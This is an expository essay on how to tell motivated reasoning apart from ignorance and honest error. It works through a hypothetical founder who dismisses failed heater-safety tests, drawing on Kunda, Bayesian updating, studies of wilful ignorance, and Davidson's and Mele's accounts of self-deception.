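# Telling motivated reasoning apart from ignorance and irrationality, and measuring it

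## Three explanations for a belief that the evidence does not support

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a goal other than accuracy influences how a person seeks, weighs or accepts evidence. Social psychologists have argued about it since the 1950s, and economists, political scientists and legal scholars later took it up, often under the name "motivated cognition". In ordinary life, people mostly use the idea to accuse others of believing something because they want to. The accusation is hard to prove, because someone whose belief goes against the evidence may not have the evidence, or may have made an ordinary mistake with it.

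The founder of a small company might believe that the portable heater she is about to launch is safe, although an outside laboratory's test reports suggest that it overheats. She may never have seen the reports, because they went to an engineer who left the company without passing them on. Or she may have read them and misunderstood the statistics. Three of her ten heaters overheated, compared with none of ten units of a reference model. The laboratory noted that a difference of this size is not statistically significant in so small a test, and she took that to mean that there is no difference. Or she may have understood the reports and put them aside because the launch is three weeks away and she badly wants it to go ahead. She tells herself that the units came from an early batch and that the laboratory's equipment is old, but she had neither of these doubts in the spring, when the same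 laboratory passed a prototype from an even earlier batch.

Clifford described a similar case in *The Ethics of Belief*, first published in 1877. A shipowner was about to send an old emigrant ship to sea. He doubted that it was seaworthy and knew that an overhaul would cost him a great deal, but he got over his doubts before it sailed.

### What each explanation claims

Ignorance is lacking knowledge of a truth, for whatever reason. (Philosophers disagree about whether someone with a true belief that falls short of knowledge is still ignorant.) If the heater does overheat, the founder is ignorant of that fact in every version of the story, since she believes the opposite. That ignorance is what needs explaining, and ignorance can explain it only if she is also ignorant of the reports.

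Epistemic irrationality is holding beliefs that one's own evidence does not support, or that do not fit together. Because the definition refers to one's own evidence, a founder who never saw the reports, and had no reason to suspect they existed, can be badly wrong about the heater and still be perfectly rational. A founder who misread the statistics had the evidence, but her confidence does not fit it. She is irrational in this technical sense even if she is clever, honest and usually careful.

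When we attribute a belief to motivated reasoning, we make a claim about what caused it. The natural alternative is unmotivated error, a mistake the person would have made whichever conclusion she preferred. The founder's misreading of "not significant" was an unmotivated error if she would have misread it the same way in a report that favoured a competitor's heater.

Ignorance concerns what evidence the person had, irrationality concerns whether the belief fits that evidence, and motivated reasoning concerns what caused the belief. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, although people often treat them as rivals and sometimes they are. If the founder left the laboratory's email unopened because she feared what it contained, she is ignorant of the reports, and a motive explains why. Or she may have made an innocent statistical mistake and then failed to check it because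 she liked the result. A motive can even lead someone to a belief that the evidence supports. A competitor who hopes that the heater is dangerous might read the reports line by line for that reason and reach the right conclusion.

Calling a biased person irrational is also harder to justify than it looks. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) distinguishes two standards that researchers apply, often without saying which. By the first, a person whose outlook rests on long experience may reasonably expect an argument against it to contain flaws, and may look harder for them. By the second, people should judge the quality of evidence without regard to whether they like its conclusion. Experiments can show which standard people follow but not which one they ought to follow, so anyone who calls the founder irrational should be ready to say which standard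 she has failed.

### Kunda's account

Much of the modern work starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of the experimental literature by the social psychologist Ziva Kunda. Kunda defined a motive as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task" and divided motives into two kinds. Someone with an accuracy goal wants to reach the true conclusion, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda counted reasoning under either goal as motivated, but Hutmacher and colleagues note that most later writers use the term only when a directional goal outweighs the accuracy goal.

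Experimenters create accuracy goals by giving people more reason to avoid mistakes without making any one answer more attractive, for instance by telling them that they will have to justify their judgement to others. In the studies that Kunda reviewed, people with accuracy goals relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. The warning helped only when it came before the information, which suggests that it changed how people took the information in. But Kunda argued that wanting to be right helps only when people already have a better method, recognise it as better and can call it to mind. A founder who has never learned what "not significant" means will not work it out by caring more about safety. This matters for diagnosis because someone can sincerely want the truth and still make a bad mistake.

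On Kunda's account, a person with a directional goal wants a particular conclusion and, rather than simply adopting it, tries to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. She searches her memory for facts and rules that would support the conclusion, and sometimes combines them into new theories. Her wish biases the search, but she does not notice that she has recalled only part of what she knows, or that with a different wish she would have recalled other things and perhaps argued the opposite. She therefore feels objective. Kunda calls this the "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she borrowed from earlier work by Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg.

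People therefore reach the conclusion they want only when they can make a seemingly reasonable case for it. When they cannot, they often accept the unwelcome one. In one experiment, Kunda and colleagues led extraverts and introverts to think that one of the two traits was good for them. Both groups shifted their descriptions of themselves towards whichever trait they had heard praised, but the extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. In a related study, people who had come to see introversion as desirable were quicker to recall their own introverted behaviour and slower to recall extraverted behaviour, which is fairly direct evidence of a biased memory search. Kunda conceded that most of the evidence for the mechanism was indirect. Researchers saw that prior knowledge limited the bias and inferred that people must have consulted that knowledge.

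If Kunda is right, an investigator cannot rule out motivated reasoning just because the founder has reasons for her belief. If a heater had caught fire on her own desk, she would probably have given up the belief, because she could not have made a case for it. But a small test on an early batch leaves her room to object that the sample was too small or the batch unrepresentative. Her objections may even be sound, since a motivated reasoner looks for the best ones available.

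She also doesn't have to know what she is doing. In a short guide reprinted in Mooney's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan described a classic experiment from the 1950s. Psychologists showed students from two Ivy League colleges a film of a football game between their teams, and the students from each college were more likely to judge a disputed call correct when it favoured their own side. Kahan wrote that the students wanted to stand by their colleges but did not treat this as a reason for seeing what they saw. He added that one needs a good experimental design to be sure of that. However, Fiedler, Habibnia and colleagues (2023), in *Motivated Cognition in Cooperation*, read Kahan's own work on group loyalty as describing an often deliberate process.

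Kahan also warns that calling a belief motivated describes a process but explains nothing until somebody names the goal and the mechanism through which it worked. Without them the argument is circular, because the only evidence that someone holds the belief because it suits her is that it suits her. In the heater case, the goal might be to protect the money that depends on the launch, or the founder's picture of herself as a careful engineer. The mechanism might be that she looked for faults only in the reports she disliked. Each of these is a separate claim that could turn out to be false.

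### The dispute over whether motives are needed

Early researchers assumed that people believe things because they want to. In the 1970s, critics pointed out that nearly every experiment on the subject could also be explained without motives. A student who attributes a good mark to ability and a bad one to bad luck may be protecting her pride, or she may have done well in the past and be drawing a sensible inference from her record. Similarly, if the founder has brought three heaters to market without an accident, then given what she knows, a failed test really is more likely to be the laboratory's mistake. Some psychologists concluded that the dispute could not be resolved, because either side could explain any result. Others preferred the explanation without motives as the simpler one, since it relied on ordinary processes of inference that everyone already accepted.

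Kunda answered with experiments that were harder for the critics to explain. In one, all the participants watched a man get a perfect score in a sample of a history quiz. Some were randomly assigned to expect him as their partner in the coming game, and others to expect him as their opponent. Those expecting a partner judged him better at history than those expecting an opponent did. Those expecting an opponent thought that luck played a larger part and that the average student would do better at the task, both of which make a perfect score less impressive. Even they rated him above average, so the same limit applied here. Because the assignment was random, the two groups had no reason to differ in what they believed beforehand. Kunda also drew on studies in which people argued against their own views and then shifted towards what they had said. The shift disappeared when a tranquilliser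 suppressed their physical arousal, which is hard to explain if only inference is involved. She also used the critics' argument from economy against them, writing that one motivational process covered all the findings, while they needed a new assumption about prior beliefs for each study.

Her conclusion that a purely cognitive account was "no longer tenable" has held up insofar as motivated reasoning does occur, which Hutmacher and colleagues do not doubt. But they think most individual studies still cannot distinguish the effects of wishes from those of prior beliefs, because people usually already believe what they want to be true, and both push their judgement the same way. They describe a 2024 experiment by Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto that tried to separate the two. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then judged the methods of a fictitious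 study, some without knowing its results. Beliefs and wishes both contributed to the bias. A critic could still object that people may report a belief because of a wish, or form a wish because of a belief.

Motivated reasoning is harder to identify in the founder than in a group. Experiments that randomly assign people to want something can establish that wanting it shifts their judgements on average. But nobody randomly assigned the founder to want the launch, and her wishes developed alongside her experience, so their effects on her belief are hard to separate.

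### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

Most methods for separating wishes from prior beliefs treat belief as a matter of degree, usually measured as a probability from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Suppose that before any test, the founder thinks the probability that her heater has a dangerous fault is 0.2. To her, the heater is four times as likely to be sound as faulty, so the odds of a fault are 1 to 4. The probability she starts with is her prior, and the probability she holds after seeing the evidence is her posterior.

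How far she should move depends on the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say that the laboratory's test fails 80 per cent of faulty designs and also, being imperfect, 20 per cent of sound ones. A failed test is then four times as probable if the heater is faulty, and the likelihood ratio is 4. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the correct change:

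posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1/4) × 4 = 1

Odds of 1 to 1 equal a probability of 0.5. Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 designs like hers, 20 are faulty and 80 are sound. Sixteen of each kind fail the test, so half of the designs that fail are faulty.

After one failed test, she should think a fault as likely as not. It would be a mistake for her to stay at 0.2, or for anyone to demand that she be sure of a fault. The calculation does not include her wish to launch, so the rule can serve as a benchmark. Fiedler and colleagues write that standard economic theory often models people as updating this way, weighing new information against their priors whether or not it fits their goals. The rule does not cover where the prior should come from, however, and Hutmacher and colleagues point out that weighing new evidence against old is sound only if the person obtained the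 old evidence soundly.

The same arithmetic shows why diagnosis is difficult. If the founder never saw the report, her belief rightly stays at 0.2. If she misread it as no evidence either way, or explained it away because she wants to launch, she in effect used a likelihood ratio of 1, and her belief also stays at 0.2. Because the final belief is the same in all three cases, an investigator has to find out how she reached it.

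Some of the questions are cheap to answer and make others unnecessary. There is no point in asking how the founder weighed a report that never reached her. A sensible order begins with what records and interviews can reveal about one person and moves on to what usually takes an experiment:

1. Did the evidence reach her, and if it did not, why not?
2. Does her belief fit the evidence she had, and is there any sign that a wish produced the misfit?
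3. Did she ask as much of the reports she liked as of the reports she disliked?
4. Could an honest difference in starting beliefs account for the way she treated them?
5. What does she, or someone in her position, make of evidence of the same quality that points the other way?
6. Where one can calculate the correct change of belief, does she fall short of it more often when the news is bad?
7. Does the belief change when the motive does, for instance when she no longer stands to gain from the launch?

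## Checking whether the evidence was available

An investigator should first find out whether the founder saw the laboratory's reports. If she did not, the reason matters, because only some possible reasons involve a motive.

### What counts as ignorance

Philosophers who disagree about what ignorance is argue mostly about people who are right by luck. In a 2011 paper, Rik Peels describes looking at his living-room clock, which has always worked, and seeing that it reads three o'clock. It is three o'clock, but the clock stopped a day earlier. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but most philosophers would deny that he knows the time, because he is right only by coincidence. Peels thinks it implausible to call this ignorance, because he takes ignorance to be the lack of true belief. Pierre Le Morvan defends the older and more common view that ignorance is the lack of knowledge,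 which implies that Peels is ignorant of the time in this example.

Peels also argues that a true belief cannot be a kind of ignorance, because blameless ignorance is supposed to excuse people at least partly and a true belief does not. The director of a demolition company has an excuse for knocking down an old barn if he blamelessly has no idea that it is a historical monument, but not if he correctly believes that it is one without knowing it. Le Morvan replies that ignorance excuses an act only when it is relevant to the act, and that the director's lack of knowledge in the second case is irrelevant because his belief was already enough reason to leave the barn alone.

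Le Morvan's best counterexample is a man who bumps his head in 1695 and so comes to believe Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians took another three hundred years to prove. On Peels's view, the bump ended his ignorance that the theorem is true. Gullible people would likewise become less ignorant by believing whatever they heard, as long as some of it was true. But Le Morvan's view has the odd consequence that a man who wrongly thinks a Canadian robbed him is ignorant that a Canadian robbed him, since nobody can know a falsehood. Le Morvan accepts this, while Kyle (2021), in *Truth and Ignorance*, argues that defenders of Le Morvan's view cannot explain away such apparent absurdities if knowledge requires truth. Peels concedes that the two sides may simply have different intuitions about the word "ignorance".

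The dispute does not affect the case of the founder, whose belief is false, but the two views would give different answers about a salesman who correctly believes the heater is dangerous only because he dislikes its designer, and has no evidence for it. An investigator can avoid the dispute by recording what each person believed separately from what each had seen.

### Four ways to be without the evidence, or unmoved by it

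If the engineer left without passing on the reports and nobody else mentioned them, the founder's ignorance is inadvertent, because she could not have decided against reading reports she had never heard of.

She might instead have known about the reports and judged that reading them would take too much time or money. Perhaps they ran to hundreds of pages of raw measurements, and she would have had to hire a statistician. The economist Anthony Downs explained voters' ignorance in a similar way in 1957. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who spends her evenings studying policy puts in far more effort than the expected benefit justifies. Ignorance of this kind can be sensible, even when the information later turns out to have been worth the trouble.

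In motivated ignorance, the person doesn't want to have the knowledge, even if it is easy to get. The philosopher Daniel Williams separates the two by asking whether the person would still avoid the information if it were free, a question he takes from research on information avoidance. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease or HIV turn down tests that are free, accurate and anonymous, so they must have some other reason, most obviously that they dread the result. Other people avoid knowledge because it would force them to act, like a woman who does not look into her husband's affair because she would then have to leave him. Others want to be able to say truthfully that they did not know. If the founder expects a lawsuit, she may prefer never to have opened the laboratory's email.

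In motivated ignorance, unlike motivated reasoning as Kunda described it, a person can be fully aware of what she is doing. She can leave a letter unopened, for example, and admit that she is afraid of bad news. She also needs no particular conclusion in mind, since she does not know what the letter contains. Her choice may be practically rational if she has sensibly judged that knowing would do her more harm than good, but that does not make her belief any better supported by evidence.

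The fourth possibility is that the founder read the reports and resisted them. In *What is Knowledge Resistance?*, Glüer and Wikforss define knowledge resistance as an irrational response to empirical evidence that a person has available. In the narrow sense, the person has the evidence, and something such as a wish interferes with how she draws conclusions from it. They also consider a wider sense that would include people who avoid evidence they could easily have had and people who dismiss evidence because they trust the wrong sources for bad reasons. They exclude occasional miscalculations, and they would not blame someone who grew up in a closed sect and reasoned well from the little she was told. They also would not automatically include people who missed something because they had too little time or attention.

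Writers use these terms in overlapping ways. Woomer (2015), in *A Unified Account of Motivated Ignorance*, uses "motivated ignorance" both for people whose motives keep them from attending to evidence and for people who attend to it but do not change their beliefs. An investigator should therefore say which of these the founder did, because proving that someone left an email unopened takes different evidence from proving that they explained away its contents.

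### Motivated ignorance that nobody chose

Freedman (2024) argues in *Knowing Better* that ignorance that suits someone is not always wilful. To be wilfully ignorant, a person must have at least an inkling of the unwelcome truth and avoid it with some degree of self-awareness. Someone who has never considered the matter has no such inkling, but may still benefit from not knowing. Freedman calls this deep motivated ignorance.

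Freedman's main case is what the philosopher Charles Mills called white ignorance, meaning ignorance in which racial domination plays a causal role. Mills pointed out that once legal segregation had ended in the United States, people could think of the competition between Black and white Americans as fair and blame Black poverty on laziness. White people who believed this did not have to ask how much of their own wealth they owed to earlier discrimination, and they had a reason to dismiss calls for reparations. Freedman adds that the relevant facts are easy to find, since fifteen minutes online is enough to learn that Black Americans make up nearly 13 per cent of the population and hold less than 3 per cent of the wealth. Some people who lack these facts have avoided them, while others absorbed the false account from the institutions around them and never thought to check it.

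Freedman thinks that people who never thought to check can still be to blame, because they benefit at the expense of others and could easily get the facts. She makes allowances when the facts are hard to get, when the person gains nothing at anyone else's expense, and when upbringing has cut someone off from other views, as with a 17-year-old raised in a Ku Klux Klan community. Her definition of motivated ignorance is much narrower than Williams's. It covers only ignorance that protects the advantages of a dominant social group, so it would exclude a man who refuses a test for Huntington's disease.

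Freedman's point about blame is easier to accept than her category is to use in a diagnosis. She holds that privilege gives people a reason not to know, whether or not they are aware of it. Williams counts ignorance as motivated only if the person's own motives cause it. In Mills's account, much of the cause lies in schools, newspapers and other institutions, and an individual may have picked up the false belief without any wish of her own contributing. Suppose the founder never wondered whether anyone had tested her heater. She profits from not knowing, and we might well blame her for not asking, but her profit is not evidence that a wish stopped her from asking. To show that, an investigator would need to find something she did, or didn't do, because of the wish.

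### How to run the check

Records are the best place to start, since the founder's memory of what she read may itself be biased. Email logs and meeting notes can show what the laboratory sent, whether she opened it and whether anyone told her the result. They may also show what she suspected, for example if she told her assistant to hold back anything from the laboratory until after the launch.

The investigator should then ask her how probable she thinks it is that the heater overheats, and write down the answer before showing her anything. Next, the investigator should offer her the missing information in a form that takes no money and little effort to use. A long technical report takes a lot of effort for a busy person who is weak at statistics, even if she gets a free copy. She needs a one-page summary in plain language, some time in the working day to read it, and someone who can answer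 questions. Williams asks what she would do if the information took no money or effort to get, and this offer lets the investigator observe that. The investigator should offer the summary before revealing its contents, because simply reading it aloud would not show whether she would have looked. If she declines, the investigator can then tell her what it says. Either way, she gives her estimate again at the end.

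| What the founder does | What this makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the summary and raises her estimate of the danger | That she resists the evidence | She had never heard of the reports, found them too costly to read, or had been avoiding them |
| Declines to read the summary | That cost was what put her off | She does not want to know, expects to learn nothing from it, or is not paying attention |
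| Learns the contents and keeps her estimate | That missing information explains her belief | A wish, a mistake, or a good reason to discount the reports |

Even if she changes her mind promptly, that does not show that she wasn't avoiding the reports earlier. She may read the summary now because someone is watching or because refusing would look bad, so the records matter even when she cooperates. The offer is most informative when the person had never considered the question. According to Freedman, such a person may accept the truth on learning it and begin to ask what else they have missed, or may refuse to accept it. Those who refuse are no longer deeply ignorant, because they have more than an inkling of what they are rejecting.

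### Why an unchanged belief does not prove a motive

If the founder reads and understands the summary but still says that the heater is safe, she may be right to have changed her mind little or not at all. Glüer and Wikforss imagine a detective who finds bloody fingerprints in a butler's pantry and then learns that the lord of the manor stood to gain from the murder and had faked his alibi. The fingerprints are evidence against the butler, but the detective would be wise not to conclude that he did it, because she should consider all the evidence together. The founder may similarly have test results of her own that the investigator has not seen. She may also have started out so confident, or have such good grounds for distrusting the laboratory, that its reports should hardly change her mind.

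The investigator may also have measured what someone says rather than what they believe. Glüer and Wikforss note that after the American presidential election of 2020, polls found that between half and 70 per cent of Republican voters agreed that the election had been stolen. Some of them may have agreed only to show support for their side. The founder has a similar reason to tell her investors that the heater is safe, whatever she privately thinks. A confidential question, or an invitation to bet on the next test, would give her less reason to say something she doesn't believe.

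People can also accept a fact and keep their view because the view never depended on it. Someone who thinks that killing is always wrong can rationally keep opposing the death penalty after learning that it deters murder. If the investigator asks the founder whether the launch should go ahead, her answer will depend partly on how much risk she thinks a customer may reasonably bear. Asking her instead how likely the heater is to overheat keeps that judgement out of her answer.

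A founder who passes all these checks may still have misunderstood the statistics. But if their belief doesn't change after they receive the information, that rules out the most innocent explanation, which is that they held the belief only because they lacked the information.

### Measuring avoidance in experiments

It is hard to say what a single person would have done if she had known the facts. Experimenters can get around this by telling some people the facts and letting others choose whether to find out. The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang.

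In the basic version, one participant chose between two ways of paying herself and a stranger. Option A gave her $6 and the stranger $1, while option B gave each of them $5. Of the 19 people who made this choice, 14 (74 per cent) took the even split.

In a second version, the chooser could see her own payments, still $6 for A and $5 for B, but not the stranger's. She knew that the stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, with A giving the stranger $5 and B giving $1. She could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost. Anyone who cared about the stranger had good reason to click, since in one case she would want B, and in the other A was better for both of them. But 14 of the 32 choosers (44 per cent) did not click. Among those whose hidden payments matched the basic version, only 38 per cent chose the even split, about half the earlier rate. The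 groups were small, but the design has become a standard way of measuring wilful ignorance because it puts Williams's test into practice. The information is free, everyone knows it is available, and experimenters can count who looks.

*Ignorance by Choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, combined the later studies, covering 6,531 participants and more than 33,000 decisions. On average, 40 per cent of participants avoided the information, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when experimenters simply told people the consequences. Vu and colleagues read the results as consistent with people using ignorance as an excuse to take the money and still think well of themselves.

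The 40 per cent includes everyone who did not look, whatever their reason, so it overstates how many people were protecting a self-image. Some participants would have taken the larger payment anyway and had no use for the information. Vu and colleagues found signs of such selection. People who chose to look were about 7 percentage points more generous than people who received the information without asking. From this we can roughly estimate how selfish the others were, if we assume that choosing to look does not itself make anyone more generous and that the pooled averages can be combined. If 60 per cent of people look and are 7 points more generous than average, the remaining 40 per cent must be about 10 points less generous than average when told the facts (0.6 × 7 ≈ 0.4 × 10). On these figures, those who did not look were somewhat more selfish than the rest, but many of them would have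 been generous if they had known.

Selection also cannot explain why generosity fell. If the only people who did not look were those who would take the larger payment anyway, generosity would have stayed the same. Inattention can explain a fall, because a participant who clicks through the screens without noticing the button will probably take the $6, even if she would have shared had she known the facts. The drop of 15.6 points could therefore reflect both excuses and carelessness, and we cannot determine from the drop alone how much is due to each.

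Carelessness should not depend on whether someone expects good or bad news. If the founder leaves most of her email unread, the laboratory's unopened message is weak evidence about her motives. It would be stronger evidence if she had opened everything the laboratory sent in the spring, when she expected good news, and stopped opening its messages after an engineer warned her that the new units were running hot.

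## Checking whether the belief is irrational and whether a motive caused it

If the founder read the laboratory's reports and still thinks the heater is safe, the investigator must find out whether her belief fits the evidence she had, and what caused the belief.

### Two ways for a belief to be irrational

The founder may have failed to respond to her evidence. Suppose she reads that three of her ten heaters overheated and thinks no more about it, because she assumes she can't learn anything from such a small test. Her beliefs may be consistent with one another, but she has changed her mind less than she should have.

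Or her beliefs may be inconsistent. Suppose she says that the laboratory never makes mistakes, that it found a fault in her heater, and that her heater has no fault. These claims cannot all be true, and an investigator can tell that without knowing anything about heaters. To show that she failed to respond to her evidence, the investigator has to judge how strong that evidence was, which may take an engineer or a statistician.

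Incoherence is easier to detect, but a coherent set of beliefs can still be irrational. The founder can make her beliefs consistent by deciding that the laboratory is incompetent, but if she has no grounds for thinking so, her mistake is now in her judgment of the laboratory.

In *Problems of Rationality* (2004), the American philosopher Donald Davidson described making a mistake of the more innocent kind. He and a companion hired a guide to find cheetahs in a Kenyan national park. Afterwards Davidson remarked that the guide had a high voice for a man, that Helen was an odd name for a man, and that it was strange for him to be wearing a skirt. Davidson called his assumption that the guide was a man stereotyped and stupid. But it had never occurred to him that the guide might be a woman, so he had not rejected that possibility despite the evidence.

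Rejecting it would have been what Davidson calls weakness of the warrant. Someone shows this weakness when she judges that all her evidence, taken together, makes a claim more probable than not, but still does not accept it. She breaks the requirement of total evidence, the rule that we should believe whichever hypothesis all our relevant evidence best supports. Davidson thought that anyone who has beliefs must follow this rule most of the time, because otherwise we could not make sense of her as believing anything. So a person who breaks it departs from her own standards as well as ours. A founder who misread "not significant" did not see what her evidence was evidence for, like Davidson with his guide. A founder with weakness of the warrant would admit that the reports, all things considered, point to a fault, but still believe there was none.

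People's own standards may be looser than Davidson's rule. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (2021) reports three studies in which people accepted moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things that an impartial look at the evidence does not support. Someone who believes a friend is innocent because she owes him loyalty may not think she is breaking any rule. The studies do not refute Davidson, who needs only to claim that people follow his rule most of the time. But an investigator should ask someone what her standards are before accusing her of violating them.

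### Reasons to hold a belief that are not evidence for it

So far "irrational" has meant epistemically irrational. Practical rationality concerns whether what a person does serves her aims. Davidson pointed out that "Charles has a reason to believe it" can mean either that Charles has evidence for it or that he would be better off believing it. If confidence helps the founder raise money, she has a reason of the second kind to believe that her heater is safe, but her success with investors is not evidence of whether it overheats.

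Davidson saw nothing irrational in acting to give oneself a comforting belief. The resulting belief need not be irrational either, if by then the person has found new evidence that seems to outweigh the old. He also thought that such beliefs often do good, for example when teachers overrate their pupils and so encourage them to learn.

The economist Bryan Caplan built a theory of politics on the difference between practical and epistemic rationality. Downs had argued that voters can sensibly stay uninformed, and Caplan added that they also lose little by being wrong. A man who enjoys believing that foreign trade makes his country poorer loses almost nothing by believing it, since his vote will not change trade policy. He would lose a lot of money if he were equally careless about the prices in his own shop, so Caplan expects him to think more clearly there. Caplan calls this "rational irrationality"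 because the voter is practically rational but epistemically irrational.

The founder is a poor example of Caplan's theory because a dangerous heater could ruin her. A better example is a salesman who earns his commission now and will have changed jobs before the first complaints arrive. It is less clear how people could adjust their carelessness to how much a mistake would hurt them without at least suspecting that they were making one. Philosophers who write about self-deception face a similar difficulty.

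### The four combinations

An investigator can sort beliefs by whether they fit the person's evidence and whether a wish helped to cause them.

| | The belief fits the evidence | The belief does not fit the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **No wish helped to cause it** | Ordinary sound inference: after one failed test, the founder raises her probability of a fault from 0.2 to 0.5 | Base-rate neglect: after the same test, she raises it to 0.8 |
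| **A wish helped to cause it** | Disputed: a competitor who hopes that the heater is dangerous studies the reports and finds that it probably is | Wishful dismissal: a cancer specialist refuses to believe that she has cancer |

The founder who moves from 0.2 to 0.5 belongs in the first cell even if she badly wants the launch to go ahead. Nearly everyone who makes an important judgement would like it to come out one way, so her reasoning is motivated only if her wish affected what she thought.

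Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common something is to begin with. Because the laboratory's test fails 80 per cent of faulty designs, the founder might think that a design that fails is 80 per cent likely to be faulty, forgetting that sound designs are much more common and sometimes fail too. This easy mistake leads her towards a conclusion she would hate, so it is hard to blame on her wish to launch. Her competitor could make the same mistake and welcome the result, so an error in the direction someone wants is not enough to prove a motive.

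The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) retells the philosopher Amélie Rorty's example of Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist who believes that she does not have cancer but has drawn up a detailed will and begun to write unusually affectionate letters that hint at a departure. A patient without medical training who denied having cancer might simply have misunderstood his symptoms. But if Dr Androvna has symptoms that she would recognise at once in somebody else, ignorance and honest error are unlikely, and fear is the obvious explanation.

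Some philosophers would leave the remaining cell empty. *Motivated Irrationality, Epistemic Innocence, White Ignorance* (2023) describes a "standard story" on which every motivated belief is epistemically blameworthy, because the person formed it for its benefits. Lisa Bortolotti rejects this story and argues that some motivated beliefs are "epistemically innocent". The article agrees that believing for reasons other than evidence can promote knowledge and understanding, but denies that a belief is innocent if those benefits disadvantage other people, as in the white ignorance that Mills described.

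But a belief can be innocent and still lack support. Caplan's voter and the encouraging teacher hold beliefs that benefit them or help others, but if the evidence is against those beliefs, they belong in the same cell as Dr Androvna. The competitor, by contrast, does belong in the disputed cell. His hope made him read the reports, but what he read convinced him, and he would have concluded that the heater was safe if the reports had been good. Anyone who denies that he reasoned well would have to say the same of every scientist who checked a rival's work hoping to find a mistake.

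### Self-deception

If the founder thinks the heater is safe because she wants it to be, she may seem to have deceived herself. But ordinary deception takes one person who knows the truth and another who doesn't. To be both, the founder would have to believe that the heater is dangerous and also that it is safe, and she would have to fall for a trick while knowing she was playing it. A few philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible, but most have tried to explain how it could happen.

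Davidson kept the comparison between self-deception and deceiving others, though he thought strictly lying to oneself was impossible. He imagined Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor has said discouraging things. Carlos knows the examiner and has faith in his own charm, but he is aware that on balance he will probably fail. Because the thought is painful, he has a practical reason to make himself expect to pass. He plays down the bad signs and dwells on the good ones until he does. On Davidson's account, Carlos must remain aware that the evidence points to failure, because that awareness keeps him working at the happier belief.

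To explain how Carlos can manage this, Davidson supposed that the mind has boundaries within it. A man can believe that he is bald and also believe that he is not, so long as he never combines the two into the belief that he is both. In Carlos, a boundary separates the hopeful belief from the rule that he should consider all his evidence. Davidson located the irrationality in drawing this boundary. Carlos draws it because he wishes to avoid a painful conclusion, but that wish is not evidence that the conclusion is false. Davidson described the boundaries as "conceptual aids" that nobody discovers by introspection. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* notes, he firmly denied that they divide a person into several agents.

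Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, argued that all this is unnecessary. Alfred Mele thinks that self-deception looks paradoxical only because philosophers have modelled it on deceiving someone else. A wish can bias how a person treats evidence without her intending to deceive herself, and without her ever believing the unwelcome truth. Mele proposed conditions that are together enough for self-deception, and later added the last two of the following six in response to critics:

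1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats relevant evidence in a way that a motive has biased.
3. This treatment causes the belief, and does so in the normal way and not by a fluke.
4. The evidence she has at the time supports the opposite belief better.
5. She consciously thinks there is a significant chance that the opposite is true.
6. She reached the belief by critical reflection, and is wrong to think that she conducted it properly.

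The founder could meet all six of Mele's conditions without a divided mind. She noticed the sample size and the laboratory's old equipment only when the result was bad, and she sincerely thinks that she has been careful. The fourth condition requires the evidence to support the opposite belief better, and one failed test is not enough for that, because on the figures from the heater example it leaves a fault exactly as likely as not. A second, independent failed test would raise the probability to 0.8, which would meet the condition. A founder who kept her estimate at 0.2 after the first test because of a wish would already be a motivated and irrational reasoner, whether or not we called her self-deceived. Mele's conditions are meant to be sufficient and not necessary, so failing one would not show that she wasn't self-deceived.

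On Davidson's account, the founder would also have to see that the evidence points to a fault, turn her attention away from it in order to believe otherwise, and continue to see it afterwards. An investigator might look for behaviour that makes sense only if she thinks the heater is dangerous. Suppose she tells everyone that it is safe but will not have one in her children's bedroom. She may have a hidden belief that it is dangerous, but she would also have an excellent reason to refuse if she sincerely thought it was probably safe and put the chance of a dangerous fault at 0.2. Mele similarly argues that Dr Androvna's will and letters need only show that she thinks there is a significant chance she has cancer.

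Mele's critics reply that some people seem to know the truth, not just suspect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Ellen, who insists that she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results, hurries away from her teacher and ignores an email headed "your class performance" because she dreads opening it. If she only suspected that her marks were poor, one might expect her to check at least once. But dread can keep people away from news they merely suspect, and someone who avoids her results so consistently may have no definite belief about them. Some of Mele's defenders answer that if Ellen knew the truth and just refused to think about it, she would be escaping from it rather than deceiving herself.

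Intentionalists, who agree with Davidson that self-deception is deliberate, also ask why a strong wish biases people in some cases and not in others. The founder presumably wanted her earlier heaters to pass their tests too, and perhaps she accepted bad news about those. An intention to deceive herself this time would explain the difference, but one would then have to explain why she formed it only this time. Mele answers that whether a wish biases someone depends on how bad each possible mistake seems to that person.

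For most investigations, Mele's account is the better starting point because it assumes less. It also allows for intentional acts. The philosopher Kevin Lynch suggests that self-deceivers may act on intentions such as finding any problem with the unwelcome evidence, while believing that they are trying to find the truth. The founder might have spent an evening looking for faults in the laboratory's method in this way. An investigator who claims that the founder set out to deceive herself needs more evidence. Records could sometimes provide it, for instance if they showed that she wrote a misleading test summary, expecting to rely on it months later when she had forgotten the original.

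A motive can also produce an unwelcome belief. A jealous husband may decide on scant evidence that his wife is unfaithful, although he desperately hopes she is not. An investigator who checks only whether a belief is welcome would miss this kind of motivated reasoning.

### Whether a motivated belief can be justified

Clifford thought that his shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had never sunk, because he had no right to believe it was seaworthy on the evidence he had. Few people would call an unsupported belief knowledge just because it happened to be true. It is harder to say what is wrong when a belief is true and the evidence supports it, but a motive still helps explain why the person holds it.

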